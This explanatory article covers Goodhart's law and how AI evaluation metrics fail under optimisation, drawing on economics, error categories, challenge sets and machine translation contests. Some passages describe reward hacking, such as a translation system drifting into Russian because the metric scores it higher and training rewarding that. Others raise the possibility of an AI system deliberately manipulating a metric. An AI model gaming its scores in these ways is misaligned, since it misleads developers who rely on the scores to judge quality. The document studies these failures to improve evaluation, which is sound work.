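# Why no single metric is enough for evaluating AI systems: Goodhart's law, error categories and challenge sets

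## What are metrics, error categories and Goodhart's law?

In AI evaluation, a metric is an automatic procedure that assigns a system's output a number meant to represent its quality. Developers use metrics to compare systems, to choose between versions of one system and often to train it, because a program can score thousands of outputs in the time a person needs to score one. The number is useful only to the extent that it tracks quality, and a short translation shows how it can fail to do so.

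The German sentence "Der Manager feuerte die Bäckerin" means that the manager fired the baker, and the ending *-in* marks the baker as a woman. Most English names for occupations have no such ending, so a human translator could reasonably write "The manager fired the baker." Of two machine translations, "The manager fired the female baker" and "The manager fired the male baker," only the first is correct. Each adds one word to the human version, which does not show the baker's gender. A metric that compares machine translations only with the human version, without the German, therefore has no basis for scoring the correct one higher. It may still score one of them higher, but for an unrelated reason, such as one phrase being more common in its training text. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) includes test items built on this pattern to find out whether translation metrics use the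 source sentence at all.

### Metrics, error categories and challenge sets

Every metric is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want. Here they want a translation that a competent bilingual reader would accept, and no program measures that directly. A reference-based metric compares the output with a human-written answer, called the reference, such as the human version in the baker case. Many of these metrics leave out the source by design, as Amrhein and colleagues point out, though some use it as well. A reference-free metric, also called quality estimation, uses only the source and the output. It could judge the baker case correctly, since the German ending is in the source, but only if it learned in training what the ending means. However, it has no human answer to rely on when the source is hard.

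An error category is a named kind of mistake, such as omitted content or a wrong number, that evaluators can test separately. Calling the "male baker" translation "bad" doesn't identify which kind of mistake it contains. Translation researchers have published a classification of errors, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which "omission" means that the translation leaves out content from the source and "addition" means that it includes content the source doesn't have. Amrhein and colleagues concentrate on errors of accuracy (wrong meaning) rather than fluency (clumsy language) because modern systems write fluently, human judges penalise clumsy wording less than wrong meaning, and a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can cause harm in a medical or legal text.

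An ordinary test set is a random sample of real text, so it predicts how a system will do on similar text, but an error that appears in one sentence in five hundred hardly changes the average score. A challenge set is a test set that its builders design to probe chosen error categories rather than represent ordinary use. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) describes one with 108 short English sentences, each built around a single point where French grammar differs from English. For each sentence, three bilingual native speakers of French judged, yes or no, whether each of four systems had handled that point correctly.

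The challenge set results did not line up with BLEU, for many years the standard metric in machine translation, which counts how many short runs of words the output shares with the reference. Two older, phrase-based systems differed by 2.3 BLEU points on ordinary text but by only one percentage point on the challenge set. A neural system then beat the better of those two by only 0.4 BLEU points, but by 21 percentage points on the challenge set. Part of that 21-point gap comes from the choice of sentences, since Isabelle and colleagues picked some of them with the known weaknesses of phrase-based systems in mind, so it doesn't measure the difference a user would notice on an average page. The comparison does show that BLEU scores barely reflected a large difference in grammar. A translation passes the challenge set if it gets the targeted point right, whatever else is wrong with it, so Isabelle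 and colleagues offer the set as a complement to overall evaluation.

### One sentence or a whole system

Evaluators use metrics for two different jobs. At the segment level, a metric scores one sentence (or other short unit) at a time, and it should rank the better of two translations of that sentence higher. At the system level, the metric produces one score for everything a system translated, and the scores should put the systems in the right order. Researchers test metrics at both levels by comparing their scores with human judgements. This testing is called meta-evaluation.

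A metric can rank systems well but score single sentences badly. Suppose two systems each translate 1,000 sentences, and the metric scores some translations too high and others too low, more or less at random. Over 1,000 sentences most of these errors cancel out, and the better system still gets the higher average. Systematic errors remain in the average. For example, if one system nearly always gets the baker's sex right and the other does so half the time, a metric without access to the German will miss the difference in every sentence, and so in the average too. However, if all the systems in a comparison make this mistake equally often, the metric still ranks them correctly and its flaw goes unnoticed. This is one reason why a good record at ranking systems is weak evidence that a metric detects particular kinds of error. Segment-level accuracy matters even more when a developer uses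 the metric to pick the best of several candidate translations of a sentence, because that choice depends on single-sentence comparisons.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known warning about using a proxy in this way comes from monetary economics. In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit, and the experience was "troublesome and at times unhappy", as the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the reprint of a 1975 paper. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the law's origin, explains that central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to set targets for the money supply. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships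 had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explain some of this, but the breakdown was worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

That last detail matters most. If the chosen count had only looked steady by luck, we would expect it to fall back to the level of the others, but there would be no obvious reason for it to do worse. Goodhart put the observation into a sentence at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives the wording as: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." According to *Goodhart's law*, he meant it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

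Most people know Goodhart's law in a later, shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, trace this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability. Strathern used it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the spread of audit in British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree: the more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it is also a stronger claim, because it covers measures in general without exception, whereas Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities and is qualified by "tend to".

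The American social scientist Donald T. Campbell arrived at a similar law through evaluating government programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that he arguably has priority. In a paper from the 1970s, later reprinted in a journal, Campbell (2011) wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". The second half of the law, which people quote less often, is that the indicator will also become more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", so the activity being measured gets worse along with the measure.

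Campbell's police example shows pressure on a statistic distorting both the statistic and the process it is meant to monitor. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could fail to record a complaint, or delay recording it until the case was solved, which distorted only the statistic. But a burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some the burglar had not committed, so the pressure also affected the justice system itself. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught pupils the answers to questions that would be on the test. Campbell takes this evidence seriously but calls it "predominantly anecdotal". He proposes the law "at least for the U.S. scene", and adds that Soviet experience with production goals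 suggests the problem may be universal.

### What the law claims

Proxies can still be useful. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers teach normally and aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the score becomes the goal of the teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant make the point more generally: using a metric can improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation stops helping or does harm. A developer who uses BLEU to pick the better of two translation systems may be picking well. Problems arise from selecting on the score, but Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much selection is too much. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, mention formal attempts to separate the cases in which optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from those in which it harms it.

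*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) states that the law concerns real correlations, not false ones, that depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. If those institutions change, for instance because people are now rewarded for the number, the correlation may disappear. A metric can also become less useful when nobody is aiming at it. Isabelle and colleagues expected this to happen to BLEU simply because neural systems were getting better, which would leave differences too subtle for a count of matching words to detect. Goodhart's law is not needed to explain this failure of measurement.

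Hennessy and Goodhart describe a simple model in which a true regularity fails. A statistician fits a prediction formula to honest historical data and publishes it. The formula then scores new people, who can alter the facts about themselves at some cost. Suppose one fact has weight *β* in the formula, and shifting it by *a* costs the person *ca*²/2. The shift raises the score by *βa*, so the best shift for the person is *a* = *β*/*c*. This raises the score by *β*²/*c* but leaves the true outcome unchanged, even though the formula was correct when it was fitted. With *β* = 2 and *c* = 4, everyone shifts the fact by half a unit and gains one point of score at a cost of half a point. A statistician who knows the costs can calculate the inflation in advance and subtract it, which makes the predictions as good as before. The regularity's tendency to collapse therefore depends on circumstances,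 although knowing everyone's manipulation costs is a demanding requirement.

In all these cases people respond to an incentive. A translation system has no salary or reputation to protect, so Goodhart's law does not automatically apply to it. The counterpart in AI is optimisation pressure, meaning how hard developers train, select or tune a system to raise a given score. We need a separate argument to establish whether this pressure produces the same result when nobody is trying to cheat.

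### Two claims that need separate evidence

People who argue against relying on a single score often conflate two claims. The first is that optimising one score harms what it leaves out. The second is that every available metric leaves something out. Goodhart's law concerns only the first claim.

Soviet industry, another of Campbell's examples, shows how the two can occur together in practice. Total weight, number of items and monetary value had all been useful summaries of a factory's output before planners turned them into goals. A nail factory then made its largest nails when the goal was weight and its smallest when the goal was the number of items. When the goal was monetary value, factories kept to a single product to avoid stopping to retool. (The famous single enormous nail comes from a cartoon in the magazine *Krokodil*, which Hood and Piotrowska think may be apocryphal.) Each measure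 distorted production once it became the goal, and switching to another only caused a different distortion. Campbell nevertheless assumed, as many others did, that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, though he noted that at least one earlier writer doubted it.

Either claim could be true without the other. If the planners had had an index that covered everything they cared about, factories could have raised it as high as they liked without doing harm. And a metric with gaps does no damage in training if the things it omits improve along with the things it measures. A system that its developers tune for word overlap might get better at translating the baker's sex correctly because its German improves overall. It might also stay exactly as bad at this, in which case the tuning would have neglected the problem without making it worse.

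The two claims also need different evidence. To test the optimisation claim, a researcher must compare systems before and after optimisation, using a measure other than the score that the developers optimised. Testing the coverage claim requires no training. A researcher can run existing metrics on pairs of better and worse outputs from each error category and count how often each metric scores the better output higher. Even if every existing metric failed, a better one might still be possible.

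Machine translation is the main case for both tests because the data already exist. The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, holds public contests every year. In its 2016 news contest, which Isabelle and colleagues summarise, the organisers judged the competing systems by both BLEU and human rankings. A companion contest, the metrics shared task, tests many rival metrics from different research groups against human judgements. Translations are also easier to judge than essays or conversation, where competent judges may disagree about what a good answer would contain, because the source sentence determines much of what the output has to mean. For example, "the male baker" is wrong regardless of which writing style a judge prefers.

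## Why does optimising one score harm what the score leaves out?

Optimising for a score can make it a less accurate measure of the quality it stands for, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Sometimes the score only overstates the system's quality, but in other cases the system gets worse.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant first listed them in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The regressional and extremal variants require only selection, which means keeping the outputs whose scores exceed a threshold. The causal variant requires someone to change the thing being measured, and the adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals.

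Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a score contains random error. Suppose a metric's score for each translation is its true quality plus noise, and that quality and noise are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A translation that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, because quality and noise vary equally and so each contributes half of the score on average. In general, the expected quality is the score multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from quality, here 1/(1 + 1). The top score will therefore tend to be higher than the translation's true quality.

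However, this overestimate doesn't make the selected translations worse. A translation that scores 4 has a higher expected quality than one that scores 3 (2 against 1.5), so the highest score is still the best choice. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes this variant as the most benign and also the hardest to avoid. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, it seems the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the size of the overestimate. Both views can be right, because nobody can remove the noise from an imperfect score, but anyone who knows the variances can predict its average effect. Correcting for the noise can also change which translation is the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. With a noise variance of 3, a score of 4 implies an expected quality of only 1, whereas a score of 3 with a noise variance of 0.5 implies 2. A developer who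 doesn't know the variances can use a held-out metric, one not used in training or selection. If its errors are independent of the first metric's errors, its average score for the selected translations will be close to their true quality.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimising a metric selects outputs unlike those on which people checked it. Suppose evaluators find that readers of 100-word summaries prefer the ones with more facts from the original, so they build a metric that counts facts. It works well for ordinary summaries, but the output with the most facts is a copy of the entire original, which isn't a summary. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes of such failures. The evaluators may have fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to a relationship that bends outside the range they observed. Or the formula may be right for that range but something different happens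 beyond it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of height in basketball. Taller people tend to play better, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Data on ordinary outputs can show how noisy a metric is but not where the relationship will stop holding, so this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

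Causal Goodhart occurs when score and quality are correlated but raising the score does not raise the quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a metric learned from human preferences may reward length, and a system trained on that metric will write longer answers that are no better. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a way to recognise this variant, which disappears when people only choose among existing outputs. The longest of ten existing answers is still more likely than the others to be informative, but padding a poor answer does not improve it. Causal Goodhart is therefore a risk when training a translation system on a score, but not when choosing between finished systems by their scores.

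Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with an interest in the score. If a client gives a translation contract to the bidder with the highest BLEU score, a bidder can tune its sample to BLEU or try to get the reference translations in advance. *Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies this as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the closest of the four types to Campbell's law. An AI system might also be the adversary. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the researchers judged their models too weak to manipulate the metric deliberately, but warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Those models date from 2022, so this judgement offers little reassurance about later systems.

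These variants explain why a score diverges from true quality, but not what happens to a quality that the score leaves out. Random noise in the score, for example, does not reduce that quality. To predict harm, we need to know what an optimiser gives up to raise the score. Economists had already studied this question about employees.

### Effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces a model of a worker with several tasks by discussing a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test. A standard model with only one task cannot represent the opponents' worry, because a larger bonus only produces more work. When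 there are several tasks, the bonus also affects how workers divide their attention.

In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. Teachers do some of each even without a bonus, and the school chooses how large a bonus to pay per unit of measured results. The best bonus depends on whether work on one kind of skill makes work on the other harder or easier. If the two are substitutes, more work on basic skills makes work on thinking skills harder, for instance because it takes up the same hours. If they are complements, doing one makes the other easier.

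When measurement is exact, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to *B*₁ − *dB*₂. Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort, and *d* is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit. If each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best bonus is 0.5. If the tasks are complements and each extra unit of measured effort adds half a unit of unmeasured effort, the best bonus is 1.5. The best bonus is negative when the unmeasured work that teachers give up is worth more than the measured work they add. The school then does better to discourage the measured work, even though that work is useful and can be measured perfectly.

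The most extreme result concerns a contractor who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how careful the contractor is, and without care the job is worthless. The result relies on strong assumptions. The contractor minds only the total effort, and up to a certain amount will work without a bonus and divide the time as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then moves all the effort to punctuality and makes the job worthless, so a fixed payment is best.

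The allocation problem in this model has a counterpart in AI, though wages and risk have no obvious one. An AI system has limited capacity, and its developers have limited data and training time. If the scored and unscored categories compete for these resources, improving one may make the other worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this competition directly, with a robot in place of the employee.

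The world in their model has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. The robot's proxy depends on only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute also has a minimum value. In the long run, the robot raises the proxy as far as the constraint permits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. The robot lowers the omitted attributes only because they use resources and add nothing to the score.

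Such a final state might still be acceptable, since the minimum of an omitted attribute could be tolerable. A second theorem gives conditions under which overall value is certain to fall eventually below any given level. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when attributes contribute to value separately and each becomes less valuable relative to the resources it uses as it increases. Further gains in the proxy then add too little value to make up for the losses they require.

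A small example shows the trade-off. A developer has 4 units of effort to divide among four error categories: omissions, wrong numbers, wrong names and wrong negation. The value of each category is the square root of the effort it receives, so the first unit helps more than the second. True value is the sum over all four categories, but the score covers only omissions and wrong numbers.

| Effort in each scored category | Effort in each unscored category | Score | True value |
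|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.45 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

With even effort, each category is worth 1, so the true value is 4 and the score is 2. To maximise the score, the developer moves all the effort into the two scored categories. Each is then worth √2, or about 1.41, so the score is 2.83. The other two categories are worth nothing, so the true value is also 2.83. The score has risen by 41 per cent and the true value has fallen by 29 per cent. Most of that fall comes from the second half of the shift. Moving the first half of the effort raises the score by 0.45 and lowers the true value by 0.14, whereas moving the second half raises the score by 0.38 and lowers the true value by 1.04.

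Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a similar case, a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The proxy covers revenue and engagement. As the system optimises it, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. Value eventually falls below that point whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

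### When the omitted categories do not suffer

In the example with four error categories, the developer had already spent the whole budget. Suppose instead that the developer has spent only 2 of the 4 units, half a unit on each category. The score is 1.41 and the true value is 2.83. Spending the other 2 units entirely on the scored categories raises the score to 2.45 and the true value to 3.86, which is the middle row of the table. That row is a large improvement for this developer, but a small loss for one who had divided all 4 units evenly. Raising the score starts to do harm when the only way to do it is to take effort from something else. If the developer then moves the remaining effort from the unscored categories to the scored ones, the true value drops back to 2.83, where it was with half the budget.

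A new system with plenty of room to improve is like the developer with an unspent budget. We therefore expect early gains in a metric to come with real improvements, and we should be more suspicious of later gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two further cases in which a partial proxy helps. In the first, the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so with a suitable proxy any gain in the score is a gain in overall value. This is hard to arrange because someone has to identify the omitted attributes and make sure they don't change. In the second, the proxy covers the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. A little optimisation then helps, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. If the scored categories in the example started with 0.5 units each and the unscored ones with 1.5, moving effort to the scored categories would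 raise the true value until all four were equal. After that, the developer would need a different proxy.

For AI evaluation, the most important exception is probably shared ability, as when a system's German improves overall. The error categories then resemble the complementary tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. This violates an assumption of the omitted-attributes theorem, because making the system worse at handling negation would not free resources for handling numbers.

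Optimising the score can also improve the categories it leaves out if the link between categories is strong enough. Suppose the developer can also choose general training, each unit of which counts as *k* units of effort in each of the four categories. A unit of specialised training still adds one unit to a single category. General training adds 2*k* units in total to the two scored categories, so a developer who cares only about the score will choose it if *k* is greater than 1/2. With *k* = 0.6, using the whole budget for general training gives each category 2.4 units, which produces a score of 3.10 and a true value of 6.20. With *k* = 0.4, the developer chooses specialised training and ends up with a true value of 2.83, although general training would have produced 5.06.

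If the score covered all four categories, the developer would choose general training whenever *k* was greater than 1/4. A broader score therefore gives developers more reason to improve the underlying ability instead of working on a few categories separately. Researchers can't work out from the theory how closely real error categories are linked, so they have to measure it.

### When rare errors dominate the selection

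Strong optimisation can also backfire when nothing competes for resources and a developer merely picks the highest-scoring outputs, if the metric occasionally scores an output far too high. Suppose the true quality of 10,000 translations is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the metric scores them all correctly except for a random ten, to which a bug adds 10 points. The top 300 by score have an average quality of about 0.97, because 290 of them are the best of the correctly scored translations. But the top ten are the ten affected by the bug, and their expected quality is 0.5, the same as for translations picked at random.

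The tail of a distribution describes how often extreme values occur. A normal distribution has a light tail, so large values quickly become very improbable. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times rarer, however large it already is. An extremely high score must come from extreme quality, extreme error or some of each, and if error has a much heavier tail than quality, error is the more likely explanation.

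In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out the effects of selecting by score under several distributions of quality and error, mostly assuming that the two are independent. They keep only the top-scoring fraction of options and steadily shrink that fraction. If quality and error are both normal, the correlation between score and quality among the remaining options goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If quality has a fixed range and the error is exponential, with a somewhat heavier tail than the normal, expected quality rises and then levels off. They call this weak Goodhart, because further selection neither helps nor harms. If the error instead follows a power law, expected quality rises, then falls sharply to what it would have been without any selection, which they call strong Goodhart. But if quality has a heavier power-law tail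 than the error, the score predicts quality very well among the highest-scoring options.

These differences matter even when the correlation between score and quality is 0.99. If score and quality are both normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that the score remains informative until someone keeps only about one option in 50 billion. If the error has a heavier tail, the score can become unreliable once someone keeps only the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rules of thumb, but they show that a high correlation on ordinary outputs is weak evidence about how a metric will behave under strong selection.

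El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes, and optimised a measure that underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure's correlation with the true goal was 0.8, but the setting with the highest measure reached only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that optimising a measure can go badly wrong without any cheating, because of one mistaken assumption about the user.

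Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors in language model training. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, which predicts human preferences. To limit the effect of the reward model's errors, they add a penalty for moving away from the original language model, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty can fail completely. The trained model could behave as before nearly all the time but, once in a million outputs, produce one that the reward model overrates by 10 million points. Its average reward would rise by about 10 points, the penalty could be tiny, and the outputs would be no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed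 and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the trained model as useful as we like.

To check whether real reward models make heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, although one model's results on random text were ambiguous. A targeted search for texts with very high rewards found none high enough to exploit in this way. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

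The assumption that errors are independent of usefulness is more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues think it is probably false in practice. They suggest this may explain why experiments have found overoptimisation even though rewards look light-tailed. Translated into a metric, their counterexample scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but adds normally distributed noise to middling ones. The noise has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. But if the noise varies more than quality does, almost all the highest scores go to middling outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, where the error has the same average and variance everywhere but a heavier tail for worse options. Expected quality then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

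Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyse two kinds of dependence in more detail. In one, quality and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. If quality varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising expected quality, even though the correlation among the selected outputs shrinks to zero. They call this outcome benign. It also fits the regressional example, in which each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality.

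In the other kind, the error follows a power law and worse outputs tend to receive larger errors. Expected quality then falls towards its minimum as selection becomes stricter, and it falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. Doubling a high score threshold cuts expected quality to about a quarter in one version, and to about an eighth in a version with a lighter tail. The harm therefore depends on which outputs the metric overrates as well as on the weight of the tail.

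Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and stop before it. This is reasonable, since developers rarely know enough about the errors to do the calculations above. They also consider strong Goodhart the plausible default under strong optimisation, because the better outcomes depend on narrow conditions. That claim is harder to support, because the harmful outcomes depend on particular conditions too, and the limited evidence on real reward models suggests light tails, though probably not independence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes more modestly that the known mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, so people should validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face.

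A formal argument also supports limiting optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited capabilities. Under a fairly weak condition, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the current situation, however little information the proxy carries. This proves that a useful level of optimisation exists, but not what that level is.

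## What happened when translation systems were optimised against a metric?

In each of the 2024 and 2025 WMT contests, one translation system led almost every automatic ranking but did less well with the human judges. Both systems were strong, so the contests are better evidence that scores were inflated than that translations were damaged.

Most of the metrics involved are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. COMET and BLEURT compare an output with a reference translation, and COMET also uses the source text. CometKiwi is a variant of COMET that needs no reference. The later metrics xCOMET and MetricX work with or without one.

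### How a metric gets into a system

A metric can influence a system before training starts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of training texts that the organisers recommended to entrants, with CometKiwi scores for most of the texts. An entrant could use these scores to discard badly translated texts.

The simplest way to optimise a translation system against a metric after training is reranking, also called best-of-N. The system translates a sentence several times, a reference-free metric scores each version, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

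A reference-based metric can't do this directly, because new text has no human translation to compare with. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, gets round the problem by using the system's other versions in place of the reference. If the candidates are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and *u*(*y*, *y*′) is the metric's score for *y* with *y*′ as the reference, MBR picks the candidate with the highest average score against the others:

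*S*(*y*ᵢ) = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *u*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ), summing over all *j* ≠ *i*.

The name comes from decision theory. The risk is the expected loss from choosing a translation when the right one is unknown, and the candidates serve as a sample of what the right one might be.

Suppose a German report states that sales rose by 17 per cent in March, and a system produces three translations:

- A: "Sales rose by 17 per cent in March."
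- B: "Sales rose by 71 per cent in March."
- C: "In March, turnover went up by 17 per cent."

| Candidate | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.94 | – | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.82 | – | 0.81 |

This metric hardly penalises a wrong number, so A and B score 0.94 against each other. A chance difference of 0.02 in their scores against C then leads MBR to pick B, even though A and C both have the right number. A metric that penalised wrong numbers heavily might score A and B at 0.50 against each other, and B and C at 0.40. The averages would then be 0.65 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.60 for C, and MBR would pick A.

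Reranking can only choose among the outputs a system already produces, but reinforcement learning changes the system itself. The system translates a sentence several times, and the metric scores each attempt. In a simple version, training weights each attempt by its score minus the average score, so that above-average attempts become more probable and below-average ones less probable. Suppose a system that should translate into Kazakh makes eight attempts. Seven are in Kazakh and score 0.70, and one is in fluent Russian and scores 0.78. The average is 0.71, so the Russian attempt gets a weight of 0.07 and each Kazakh attempt gets −0.01. After enough rounds, the system will write mostly Russian. Developers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward with outputs that nobody wanted.

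### Experiments that looked for weaknesses

Researchers first used these methods to find out what the metrics were missing. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose translations by MBR and examined the errors in them. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names, as in the sales figures example. With this method, researchers don't have to guess a metric's weakness beforehand, because it shows up in the chosen translations. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that neural metrics have systematic weaknesses that optimisation can exploit.

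*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan et al., 2023) reports that translation systems trained to raise their BLEURT scores produced sentences that scored well whatever the reference said. Unlike a translation with a wrong number, which is still mostly correct, these sentences didn't translate anything. This is a case of extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produced text quite unlike the translations that BLEURT was built to score.

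Both experiments were designed to find failures, so they can't show how much harm a metric does when developers use it to build a good system. The contests are better evidence of this, because the entrants also wanted human judges to prefer their systems.

### The contests of 2024 and 2025

At WMT24, Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking in every language pair. Human judges marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100, a procedure called Error Span Annotation. By their scores, Unbabel's system was among the winners in 8 of the 11 language pairs, against 9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model. (Several systems can win the same pair if the judges' scores don't separate them clearly.) In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) think the two rankings probably differ because Unbabel used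 the metric COMET to choose among candidate translations (MBR decoding) and the organisers also used COMET for the automatic ranking. The gap is modest, though, and Unbabel's system was still the best of those that participants had entered.

For WMT25 the organisers combined five scores into a ranking called AutoRank. Three came from the trained metrics CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. The other two came from GPT-4.1 and Command A, language models prompted to judge translations without a reference. The organisers put the five scores on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and rescaled the result so that the best system scores 1 and the worst scores *N*, the number of systems. AutoRank therefore shows how far a system is behind the best one rather than its position, so it can be a fraction such as 11.5.

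Before the human results came out, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that AutoRank might favour systems that rerank their outputs with metrics. It also noted that some entrants had used the organisers' method of prompting a judge as a training reward. The later result is more convincing because the organisers had named the problem before they knew which system it would affect.

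Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first automatically in all but one language pair. With human judges its performance was "considerably lower" than that of the top systems, according to Kocmi and colleagues in the WMT25 findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 pairs. The separate scores behind AutoRank had already hinted at this:

| Score | Egyptian Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Egyptian Arabic: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
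|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.639 | 0.574 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
| AutoRank (1 is best) | 1.0 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

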